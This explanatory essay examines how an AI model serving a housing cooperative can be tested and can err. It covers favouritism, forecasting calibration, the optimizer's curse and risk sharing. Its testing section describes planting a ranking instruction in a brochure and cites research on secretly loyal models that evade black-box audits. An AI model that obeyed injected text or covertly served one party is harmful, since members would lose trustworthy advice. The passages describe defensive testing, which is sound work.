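Yang and colleagues ran a version of this test with job titles. They usually gave the highest authority to an intern or other junior employee, and told the model that authority depended on responsibility for the task rather than title. Three of four models performed about equally well either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly relied on the titles. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) finds that giving an AI agent a persona of a particular gender,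 origin, religion or profession can distort its performance on tasks. This is weaker support because the identities belonged to the agent rather than the people it served, but it is another reason to check whether names alter the advice.

Members can test whether the assistant is loyal to a seller by replacing the cousin's firm with an invented one at the same price. They can also raise the cousin's quote in steps while a rival offers identical panels at the old price. If the assistant still picks the cousin at 10% above the rival, something other than price and quality is affecting the choice. Members should also vary the order of the options between runs, because *LLM Biases* (2026) describes how recommendation models tend to favour items for their position in a list or their popularity.

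Members can test the set-up by running the same table of scores without the chair's instructions. Some of her instructions may record what the group agreed, so a different result doesn't prove a breach, but each instruction that changes the result should correspond to a resolution. Members can test for outside influence by adding a line to a test brochure that asks the reader to rank the brochure's supplier first. To test confidentiality, a member can tell the assistant an invented secret in a private session, then have a neighbour try to extract it over at least ten rounds.

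Members can test whether the assistant still pursues a goal the group has dropped by replacing "cut energy bills" with "put access first", keeping everything else the same, and checking that it now ranks the plans by access. They can also ask it to list its current goals with the date the group adopted each one. Any goal with no date, or a date before the last vote, needs correcting.

Passing all these tests would make ordinary favouritism less likely, but it wouldn't rule out a hidden loyalty someone had deliberately trained into the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models that covertly advance one party's interests while appearing to work normally. According to its title, such loyalty can escape audits that examine a model only from outside. Nine households can't inspect a model's training, so they depend on its maker and independent auditors for that.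 But they can make sure the chair doesn't run the other tests alone. A lift supporter and a fund supporter could design them together, since each has a reason to look for faults the other might overlook.

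## Forecasting error and disagreement about the future

Suppose the cooperative's assistant passes all these tests, and the nine members agree that they want the plan that will be worth most to the building over 15 years, whether through lower bills, higher flat prices or interest. The assistant expects electricity prices to rise. It forecasts that the solar panels will be worth 120,000 euros and the bond fund 100,000, so it recommends the panels. Prices fall instead, and the panels are worth only 80,000 euros, while the fund would have been worth 100,000 as forecast. The group ends up 20,000 euros worse off than if it had chosen the fund, even though the assistant knew what everyone wanted and favoured nobody.

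One bad result is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because careful forecasters are sometimes unlucky. To judge how well the assistant forecasts, members need a record of many of its forecasts and a way to score them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An assistant is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. Calibration alone can be easy to achieve. Someone who knows that 70% of building projects run over budget can say "70%" about every project and be perfectly calibrated, but that forecast doesn't help anyone choose between builders.

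The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. For a single forecast it is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose three assistants forecast the same 20 events, of which 14 happen.

| Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for all 20 | 14 happened | 0.21 |
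| 90% for all 20 | 14 happened | 0.25 |
| 90% for ten, 50% for the other ten | 9 of the first ten and 5 of the others happened | 0.17 |

The second assistant is overconfident and scores no better than someone who says 50% every time. The first and third are both calibrated, but the third is more useful because it identifies the ten safer bets.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. In July 2026 its organisers reported, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had probably caught up. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. The organisers couldn't statistically distinguish its accuracy, or that of entries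 from xAI and Google DeepMind, from the superforecasters' accuracy.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes how much this means. The superforecasters answered questions once, in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where machines have an advantage, and that with so many attempts one system may pass the superforecasters by luck. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its human baseline is ageing and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

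The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the main problem by giving people and bots the same questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered 99 questions about events in the following months. On a scale where 0 means equal accuracy and negative numbers mean the humans were more accurate, the bots scored −1.25, with a margin of error of about 3.6. In the previous comparison, in 2025, they had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. By September 5, AI systems had taken first, second and fifth place in the site's seasonal cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Since these two quite different comparisons agree, the best AI systems probably now roughly match expert humans on public questions that resolve within months.

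The cooperative's question is harder in one respect, because nobody else is forecasting it. On many public questions, an AI system can start from the odds on a prediction market. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* tests leading methods on 400 past questions against a baseline that uses no language model, only the crowd's estimate where there is one and a historical rate otherwise. Only the paper's own method beat the baseline by a significant margin overall. The assistant would have no crowd estimate to start from for a lift in a particular nine-household building.

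### Forecasts over many years

The panels will be on the roof for 15 years or more, and there is little evidence on how reliable forecasts are that far ahead, because researchers don't want to wait so long for results. Even the best forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they look. In a 2015 study that Hindustan Times describes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

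In a simulated world, long-range forecasts can be checked without a long wait. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Language models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast quantities such as each civilisation's treasury. Their average error was almost five times as large for forecasts 210 turns ahead as for forecasts 30 turns ahead. The models could read the reports accurately, so the difficulty was in forecasting.

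A more capable model may not make better distant forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared models' general capability with the accuracy of their forecasts in the same game. More capable models were more accurate at 30 turns (rank correlation 0.67) but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42). The reversal appeared for quantities that can collapse, such as a treasury or a population, but not for those that rarely fall, such as the number of known technologies.

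To find the cause, the researchers gave models the rising part of simulated epidemics, in which cases grow exponentially until an intervention brings them down. More capable models again did worse. When growth was linear before a similar fall, more capable models did better. More capable models seem to spot accelerating growth sooner and then project it too far. The top of their forecast range rises with the trend while the bottom stays where it was.

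The pattern also appeared in real data. The researchers showed models five years of house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas, ending in December 2005, without saying what the numbers were. More capable models tended to be less accurate in forecasting prices three years later, after the market had turned (the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.67). Telling the models that the figures were house prices removed this effect, but similar information made no difference for periods of hyperinflation. For one of those periods, Claude Opus 4.6 remarked that a currency reform might stop the rise but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

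The Brier score can miss errors of this kind. Suppose an assistant gives a 90% chance that electricity will cost more in ten years than today. If the price falls, the assistant's Brier score is the same whether it expected a 10% rise or a tenfold one, but the cooperative's loss on the panels could be very different. Merrill and colleagues therefore also use a score that adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, which penalises a forecast more the further it is from the result.

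These findings date from May 2026 and don't cover the newest models. They still give a group whose bills have been rising faster every year good reason to ask how each plan would do if its bills stopped rising.

### Forecasts that depend on the group's choice

The cooperative doesn't only want to know what electricity will cost. It wants to know what will happen if it buys the panels, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues separate three kinds of forecast:

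- P(Y), the chance of an outcome Y;
- P(Y | X), the chance of Y in cases where X happens;
- P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. Flats in buildings with lifts may sell for more partly because richer people live in them. An assistant that reports the average price difference answers the second question, but the members need an answer to the third. The same confusion can arise when the condition is the members' own decision. If they are likely to buy panels only after electricity prices have jumped, panels will look profitable in the futures where they buy them, even if the purchase itself adds little. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, documentation from a company that sells AI forecasts, therefore directs users to a different tool when the condition is something they control.

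It is unclear how well AI systems can predict what would happen under different choices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. These predictions are hard to check in real life, because a cooperative that buys panels never finds out what the lift would have been worth. In a game, though, researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on from both versions.

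Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, did this in Freeciv with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They changed things like a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and asked each model how its forecasts would change. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance. The researchers scored the size of the effect by

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

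A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If panels would cut the cooperative's bills by 2,000 euros a year and the assistant predicts 5,000, it has the direction right but scores 1 − 3,000/2,000, or −0.5. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Models also changed their forecasts about as much after trivial edits as after substantive ones, which suggests that they treat any change mentioned as important.

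Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities but one of the weaker ones at predicting the direction of an effect. Background knowledge helped a great deal. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual on the game, its score for predicting the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13. A cooperative might get a similar benefit by giving its assistant bills from comparable buildings before and after panels were installed.

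Freeciv is very different from a housing market, so the cooperative shouldn't rely much on the exact scores. But in the main setting, between 17% and 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice as large as the real effect. The cooperative can therefore ask whether the assistant would still recommend the same plan if the benefits were half as large as forecast.

### Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

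When a group picks the plan with the highest forecast, that forecast tends to be too high, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose each of the three plans is really worth 100,000 euros, and the assistant's forecasts are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 20,000. One forecast will probably be too high and another too low, and the cooperative will choose the plan with the highest. The highest of three such forecasts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the truth, so the forecast for the chosen plan will average about 117,000. The members will get 100,000 and be disappointed, because that is about 17,000 less than the forecast led them to expect.

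Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The effect shrinks when one plan is clearly better than the others, because luck then plays a smaller part in the choice. A simulation error made the paper's original estimates of how fast it shrinks too optimistic, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published new ones in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The corrected figures for forecasting errors of 20,000 euros are as follows.

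| Gap between one plan's true value and the next | Chance of choosing the best plan | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 33% | 17,000 euros |
| 8,000 euros | 50% | 15,600 euros |
| 20,000 euros | 73% | 10,800 euros |
| 40,000 euros | 92% | 4,200 euros |

Even if all three plans are equally good, the curse can lead the group to spend money it should have kept. If each plan were really worth 80,000 euros, the highest forecast would average about 97,000, and the cooperative would think the plan a good use of its 90,000. An assistant that invents many options makes this worse. With 50 variants of a plan, all worth 100,000, the highest forecast would average about 145,000. When a plan falls short of its forecast, members may also suspect the assistant of favouring a supplier, even though an honest assistant would have disappointed them by the same amount.

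Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each forecast towards what such plans are usually worth before comparing them. In the simplest version,

adjusted forecast = m + k × (forecast − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true value of plans of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the forecasting error. Suppose m is 100,000 and τ and σ are both 20,000, so k is one half. The highest of three forecasts then averages about 124,000, which the formula adjusts to 112,000. The true value of the chosen plan also averages 112,000, so the adjustment removes the disappointment on average.

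The adjustment can change the decision when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose the assistant forecasts 120,000 for the panels with a typical error of 30,000, and 110,000 for the fund with a typical error of 5,000. The adjusted forecasts are about 106,000 for the panels and 109,000 for the fund, so the fund comes first. Without the adjustment, a group that always picks the highest forecast will favour the plans with the least reliable forecasts.

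The difficulty is finding m and τ. Statisticians can estimate them from the forecasts using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), says that Smith and Winkler's paper and the writer's own article from a year later both used this method. Three plans provide very little data, so the cooperative would need figures from other buildings. Whoever chooses those buildings can influence the result, so it would be wise to choose them before anyone sees the forecasts.

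### Nine forecasts from one model

Asking more people is another way to reduce error. If each of the nine members makes her own forecast of a plan's value, some will be too high and others too low, and the average will be more accurate than a typical member. How much more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

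σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging nine independent forecasts, each with a σ of 20,000 euros, cuts the error to about 6,700. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the error only falls to about 18,100, and averaging the forecasts of a thousand members with the same correlation would only reduce it to 17,900. At that correlation, the average of nine forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones.

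This could easily happen if every household asks the same AI model, or different models that draw on the same news. The members would see nine similar numbers and might take the agreement as confirmation. Agreement among Shao's reasoning agents was misleading in this way on the reworded puzzle. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because we don't know how strongly the errors of today's models correlate on questions like the cooperative's.

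In the Metaculus tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. The organisers added the bots with the best past results first, so weaker bots, and not only shared errors, could explain the decline. Still, the result shows that adding more AI forecasts doesn't reliably improve on a few good ones. The maker of the best open-source bot included xAI's Grok because its errors had little in common with those of the bot's other models.

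The cooperative could ask members to write down their own estimates before they consult any assistant. It could then use two or three models from different companies and give them different sources. Shared errors matter less when they don't change how the three plans rank. For example, if every forecast assumes the same wrong inflation rate and this affects all three plans equally, the ranking stays the same.

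### Agreement that rests on opposite predictions

Independent members will sometimes expect quite different futures, which can lead them to make agreements they would regret. Suppose one household in the cooperative could sell its share of the solar power to another at a fixed price for five years, and the assistant offers to arrange this for a fee of 100 euros. If electricity prices rise, the buyer gains 900 euros and the seller loses 1,000. If prices fall, the buyer loses 1,000 euros and the seller gains 900. The buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that prices will rise, and the seller thinks there is an 80% chance that they will fall.

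| In hundreds of euros | Prices rise | Prices fall | What the member expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | +9 | −10 | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
| Seller | −10 | +9 | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
| Together | −1 | −1 | |

Both members want the contract, so by the Pareto condition it is better for the two of them than no contract. Yet together they lose 100 euros whatever happens. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious because people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He argues that it does not bind the group. A tribute to him, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that both agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

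The argument against acting on such agreement is that no single view of the future supports it. The contract is worthwhile for the buyer only if the chance of a rise is above 53%, and for the seller only if it is below 47%. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of them is making a mistake, and an assistant that arranges the contract takes advantage of that mistake. Insurance is different because it doesn't depend on either party being wrong. Two people can agree that there is a 1% chance of a fire, and one may still gladly pay the other to carry the risk.

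There is also a serious case for acting on it. Both members are adults who have asked for the contract, and an assistant that refuses is replacing their judgment with its own. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show how much members may feel they lose if it refuses. Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Critch and Russell argue that people will be more willing to share an AI system, rather than each getting their own, if it offers terms like these.

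The cake example has the same structure as the electricity contract. Splitting the cake yields a total of 40, and giving it all to one person yields 30 whatever its colour. The two sides therefore agree about the numbers and disagree about whether a member's interest is what she expects to get or what she will get. For a group assistant, what she will get seems the better guide when common money is at stake, since the members will have to live with the result. But the assistant shouldn't simply veto the contract, because it can first tell the buyer that her neighbour is 80% sure of the opposite and ask why. That conversation would probably prevent many spurious agreements. Critch and Russell themselves assume that each side knows what the other believes and has stopped changing its mind. If the two households still want to bet with their own money, it is hard to see why the assistant should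 stop them.

An assistant can miss spurious agreement if it collects only scores. Nine members might all rate the bond fund highly, five because they expect interest rates to rise and four because they expect them to fall. The scores would look like unanimous support, but news about interest rates could split the group at once. Recording each member's main reason beside the score would reveal the conflicting forecasts.

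### Giving more weight to members whose predictions come true

When members hold the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem allows an assistant to add up their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell prove that this no longer works when beliefs differ. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another, with each member judging by her own beliefs. To follow such a policy, an assistant must value each option for a member using that member's own picture of the world. It must also update the weights as events unfold:

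current weight of a member = starting weight × probability she gave to what has happened

Suppose the buyer and the seller start with equal weights and electricity prices rise. If the buyer had given this a probability of 0.8 and the seller 0.2, the ratio of the buyer's weight to the seller's becomes 4 to 1. If they make the same predictions again and prices rise again, it becomes 16 to 1. In the cake example, a red cake moves the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then has a weighted value of 9 × 30 = 270, compared with 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200 for splitting it. No fixed weights could make the robot keep the promise that gave both of them 27.

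Members might well accept this rule in advance, because each expects her own predictions to come true. They seem much less likely to accept it afterwards. The seller has been wrong about electricity twice, so the assistant will now give her comfort, her savings and her access to her own flat a sixteenth of the weight it gives the buyer's. She still has a vote, and would have good reason to use it to replace the assistant. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on people remaining willing to honour them after the implicit bets are settled.

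The rule can also be harsh on people who have bad luck. Suppose a member thought there was only a 20% chance that she would need a lift within five years, and her neighbour put it at 80%. If her knees then fail, her weight falls to a quarter of her neighbour's just when she needs the lift. Members with more time, or a better forecasting service, would also gain a growing say over matters unrelated to forecasting. The rule may suit a joint venture between two companies, which enter it to make money and can price the risk, but it fits badly with a cooperative whose statutes give every member one vote.

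The cooperative could keep the benefit of shifting weights by applying them only to forecasts, not to members' welfare. After two price rises, the buyer's forecasts would count 16 times as much as the seller's. If the buyer again gives a rise an 80% chance and the seller gives it 20%, the assistant would use a combined forecast of about 76%. Members would give up some of the benefit they expect under their own beliefs, as Alice and Bob do when they settle for 20 each instead of an expected 27. But being wrong about electricity would not reduce how much the seller's need for a lift counts.

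## Advice on group investments

Members who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether to act on it. A retired member who lives on her savings may turn down an investment that her neighbour, whose household has two salaries, would make. Financial advisers ask each client how much risk she will accept. A group assistant can ask every member the same question, but it can't combine their answers into a risk level for the group until the members have agreed how to share gains and losses.

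### Risk tolerance depends on the shares

Risk tolerance is an amount of money that measures how large a gamble a person will take. Someone with a tolerance of 10,000 euros would be about equally happy to accept or decline an even chance of winning 10,000 euros or losing 5,000. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) uses this interpretation, which comes from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the certain sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For a cautious person, it is lower than the gamble's average result, and it can be negative, meaning she would pay to avoid the gamble.

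Robert Wilson set out the group version of the problem in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968). He defined a syndicate as a group of people who must make one decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, and asked when such a group can act as if it had a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. The group needs a sharing rule before it can have either, because each member judges a venture by her own share of the payoff.

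In Smith's analysis, a member with risk tolerance t who holds a share s of a venture wants the group to act as if its tolerance were t/s. If her own tolerance is 10,000 euros and she holds a third of the venture, she wants the group to act as if its tolerance were 30,000. If she holds a tenth, she wants that figure to be 100,000, even though her own attitude to risk is the same. Smith's example for a large company is a shareholder with a personal tolerance of 100,000 dollars who owns 10,000 dollars' worth of a company valued at 10 billion. She would want the company to act as if its tolerance were 100 billion dollars.

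### A venture shared by three households

Suppose three of the cooperative's households are considering investing together in a local wind project that is equally likely to gain 80,000 euros or lose 40,000. Their risk tolerances are 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 euros. The project gains 20,000 euros on average, but whether they should invest depends on how they would share the gain or loss.

The simplest case to calculate is exponential utility, which means that a person's tolerance stays the same however rich or poor she becomes. The value of a gamble to her is then

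certainty equivalent = −t × ln(E[e^(−x/t)])

where x is the amount she receives and E is the average over the possible results. If the households share gains and losses in proportion to their tolerances, the group as a whole has a tolerance of 100,000 euros, the sum of the three. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) defines a group's tolerance in the same way. The project is then worth

−100,000 × ln(½e^(−0.8) + ½e^(0.4)) ≈ 2,990 euros

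to the group. The table compares this with splitting everything equally.

| Household's tolerance | Gain or loss, proportional shares | Value to the household | Gain or loss, equal shares | Value to the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +8,000 / −4,000 | 300 | +26,667 / −13,333 | −6,580 |
| 20,000 | +16,000 / −8,000 | 600 | +26,667 / −13,333 | −2,010 |
| 70,000 | +56,000 / −28,000 | 2,090 | +26,667 / −13,333 | 3,850 |
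| All three | +80,000 / −40,000 | 2,990 | +80,000 / −40,000 | −4,740 |

Under equal shares, the project is as bad for the most cautious household as a guaranteed loss of about 6,600 euros. The boldest household can't fully compensate the other two, because it gains less than they lose.

Tolerances add up when shares are proportional to them, because every household then faces the same gamble relative to its tolerance. A gain of 8,000 is 0.8 times the first household's tolerance, and a gain of 56,000 is 0.8 times the third's. All three therefore reach the same decision on this project. The same holds for any other venture as long as they agree on the odds, so they don't need to vote.

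Under equal shares, the three households want the group to act as if its risk tolerance were 30,000, 60,000 and 210,000 euros respectively. Smith proves that if a group's choices respect its members' unanimous preferences, its tolerance must lie between the lowest and highest of its members' figures, but narrowing that range requires further assumptions. So "What is our risk tolerance?" has no single correct answer for these households, and an assistant that gives one is choosing between their preferences.

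An assistant could easily choose badly by averaging the households' risk tolerances, even though this looks like a fair compromise. The average of the three tolerances is about 33,300 euros, and a single investor with that tolerance who took the whole gamble alone would value the project at minus 17,800 euros. If the assistant treated the group as that investor, it would tell the households to reject a project that could benefit all of them.

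The size of the investment matters as much as the shares. If the households could buy into a third of the project, an even split would be worth about 150 euros to the most cautious household, 1,130 to the second and 1,910 to the boldest. The total is slightly more than they would get from the whole project with proportional shares. This is useful for the cooperative, whose statutes may require equal shares of anything bought with common money. If an investment can be divided, like a bond fund but unlike a lift, the cooperative's assistant could look for the largest amount that the most cautious member would still accept on equal terms.

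Exponential utility is a simplification, since people usually accept larger risks as they get richer. Smith gives the example of a company that faces an even chance of 5 million dollars or nothing and whose three owners have different kinds of utility function. With equal shares, the owners want the company to value this gamble at 1.99, 2.20 and 2.18 million. If they can first trade shares until each holds as much as she wants, all three want a value of about 2.15 million. The agreement is no longer exact, but it is close enough for most purposes.

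### Asking the wrong person

Some advisers ask a company's executives for its risk tolerance. According to Smith, Howard typically got answers of about a sixth of the book value of the company's equity. Smith calculates that shareholders with no more than 5% of their wealth in a company should want a tolerance at least as large as the company's whole value. One would expect an answer of about a sixth from a manager whose entire wealth is in the firm. Smith concludes that the executives' figures may reflect their own interests, which the duty of loyalty requires them to set aside.

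An assistant that takes the group's risk tolerance from whoever set it up could make this mistake too. But the cooperative's members may resemble the manager more than the shareholders. Many of them have most of their wealth in the building, and they can't spread the risk by selling part of a flat. An assistant that applied a rule of thumb from listed companies would probably push them to take too much risk.

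Smith also shows that maximising market value, a standard goal in finance, can go against every owner's wishes. In one calculation, three owners choose between a certain 2 million dollars and an even chance of 5 million or nothing. The gamble would sell for 1.8 million in Smith's small model of a market, so a company that maximises market value takes the certain 2 million, even though all three owners prefer the gamble. The price reflects what a little more of the gamble is worth to people who already hold some, rather than what the whole gamble is worth. The conflict arises only when owners can't insure against the risk by trading other securities, which is likely when the risk is specific to one small building.

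### Fees, fairness and beliefs

Proportional shares determine who bears the risk, but not who gets the benefit. The boldest household could ask the most cautious for a fixed fee of 200 euros in return for taking on most of the gamble, and the cautious household would still come out about 100 euros ahead. Any such fee leaves the division of risk efficient. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) traces this problem to Karl Borch, who in 1962 treated the choice among efficient rules as a matter for negotiation. Hans Bühlmann and William Jewell later proposed choosing among them by a condition of long-run fairness. An assistant that calculates one efficient split as if it were the only one therefore leaves out how to divide the benefit, on which the households' interests conflict.

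Members may also care about how their result compares with their neighbours'. If the project succeeds, the boldest household gets 56,000 euros and the most cautious gets 8,000. Since richer people can usually take more risk, proportional sharing tends to send most of the gains to those who already have the most. *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (Eliashberg and Winkler, 1981) allows for this by giving each member a utility for the whole list of payoffs, including other people's. The sharing rule then depends on members' views about equity as well as their attitudes to risk. This is more realistic, but these preferences are much harder to measure with a questionnaire.

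Risk tolerance can also affect how much each member's forecast counts. When members have exponential utility but different beliefs, the efficient arrangement has the group act on a blend of their odds, weighted by tolerance. Suppose the boldest household puts the chance of success at 70% and the other two put it at 40%. A plain average would be 50%, but the blend is about 62% because the boldest household has 70% of the weight. This seems a poor way for a cooperative to form its forecasts, since willingness to lose money is not evidence of forecasting skill.

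The arrangement also requires members to bet against each other on the outcome, which brings back the problem of agreements that rest on opposite predictions. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result for groups with differing beliefs. Linear contracts, which give each member a constant fraction of every extra euro, are enough for such a group to act as one decision-maker, but they aren't always necessary. It would be simpler for the households to agree on a forecast first and then share the risk according to their tolerance for it.

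An AI system can also design the rule for sharing an investment's returns. In a 2022 project called Democratic AI, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had people play an online game in which they received unequal sums and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a common investment fund. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a sharing rule that players would vote for. When people played under this rule and under rules designed by humans, a majority preferred the AI's rule, which made up for some of the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little.

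The result is early proof that software can find a popular rule, but it doesn't apply directly to the wind project. The game rewarded people for contributing to a fund that always grew, whereas the three households have to divide a possible loss. Aiming to please a majority is also risky in a group with a persistent minority.

### Advice that follows one answer

Most research on AI investment advice concerns individuals. It shows which errors a group would face if its assistant treated it as one large client or advised its members one by one, but it can't show how well an assistant would serve a group.

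In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models use everything a client tells them. The researchers generated 1,000 artificial client profiles with details such as age, income, debts, dependants, investment timeline and stated attitude to risk. Four OpenAI models each built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the profiles, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

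When GPT-4o advised how much to put in shares, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the predictive weight. For the three GPT-5.4 models, it carried between 54% and 69%. Ross and Lo add up the squares of these weights to measure how far advice depends on a few details. The result is 1 if a single detail determines the advice and 0.1 if ten details matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares. They call this reliance on a few details heuristic collapse.

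Requiring the models to search the web made portfolios more diversified, but with the GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. The weight on risk tolerance in GPT-5.4 Mini's advice on shares rose from 54% to 63%.

Risk tolerance should matter a good deal when someone decides how much to hold in shares, so giving it a heavy weight isn't wrong in itself. Ross and Lo's stronger argument is that suitable advice depends on a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it, though they don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. A client who is comfortable with risk may still be unable to bear a loss if she needs her savings next year for a new roof. The clients in the study were artificial, and the researchers deliberately made details such as age and savings unrelated to each other, although they are related in real people. All four models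 came from one company, which has since released newer ones.

This finding is a problem for the cooperative because the advice depends mostly on risk tolerance, and a group has no single risk tolerance. If the chair tells the assistant that the group's tolerance is "moderate", that answer could determine most of the recommendation, and it may hide differences in how much loss each household can bear. Two households that plan to move within three years can't wait out a long fall in prices, however willing they are to take risks. Members can check whether the assistant accounts for this by changing one household's plans from three years to twenty and running the request again. If the advice stays the same, they should ask why the household's timeline made no difference.

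### Lifetime effects and the gender label

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and ask it for advice on saving and investing. They kept 952 responses after removing unsuitable ones. They then simulated whole lives in which people followed GPT-5.2's advice every year while prices, wages and jobs changed. Each simulated person received advice based on a request from a participant of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures updated to match the simulated person's.

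Following the advice would move most respondents closer to what economists recommend. Nearly everyone in the simulation had savings above $10,000 by age 30. Almost all invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion they held in shares fell after age 45. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

The model's advice was weaker on the finer details. It tended towards round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules. For people who had lost their jobs, it recommended sharp spending cuts even when they had enough savings to avoid them. It also let portfolios drift from their intended mix as prices moved. A more structured request, with full details and an explicit reference to planning over a lifetime, improved the spending advice but didn't correct the drift.

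Advice also varied with who was asking. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the simulation used requests written by men rather than women, by people with more financial knowledge, or by people who had used AI for financial guidance before. To find the cause of the gender gap, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the label alone. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

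The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, which real people rarely do, so the wealth figures show what the advice would yield if followed rather than its likely effect. The comparison of labels doesn't depend on that assumption, and it gives households a reason to leave names and genders out of a joint request, or to swap them and see whether the advice changes. But removing labels would address only the smaller part of the gap. If one partner writes for a couple, or the chair writes for nine households, the advice will still reflect that person's wording and choice of topics. A common form that every household fills in would probably help more.

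Some of the model's good advice also has no obvious equivalent for a group. "Hold fewer shares as you get older" makes sense for a person, but a cooperative with members aged 30 and 75 has no single age to base this on. The assistant would have to work from the dates when the members will need the money, for themselves or for the building. A portfolio can also drift until it is much riskier than the one the members approved, so when the cooperative invests, it should set a date for restoring the agreed mix.

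### Profiles that the assistant gets wrong

These studies gave the model a description of the client. In Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, the model had to find out what the client wanted by talking to her. Sixty-four participants each played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious one who wants regular income. Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, interviewed them and drew up a profile of each. Participants then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared their rankings with an expert's.

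The model captured 70% of the investors' key preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. It nearly matched the expert on growth-seeking and cautious investors, but for risk-takers it captured only 53%, compared with 89% for the expert and 50% for guessing. Some participants confused technical terms, and the model sometimes recorded preferences they hadn't expressed, especially when their answers were hesitant or contradictory.

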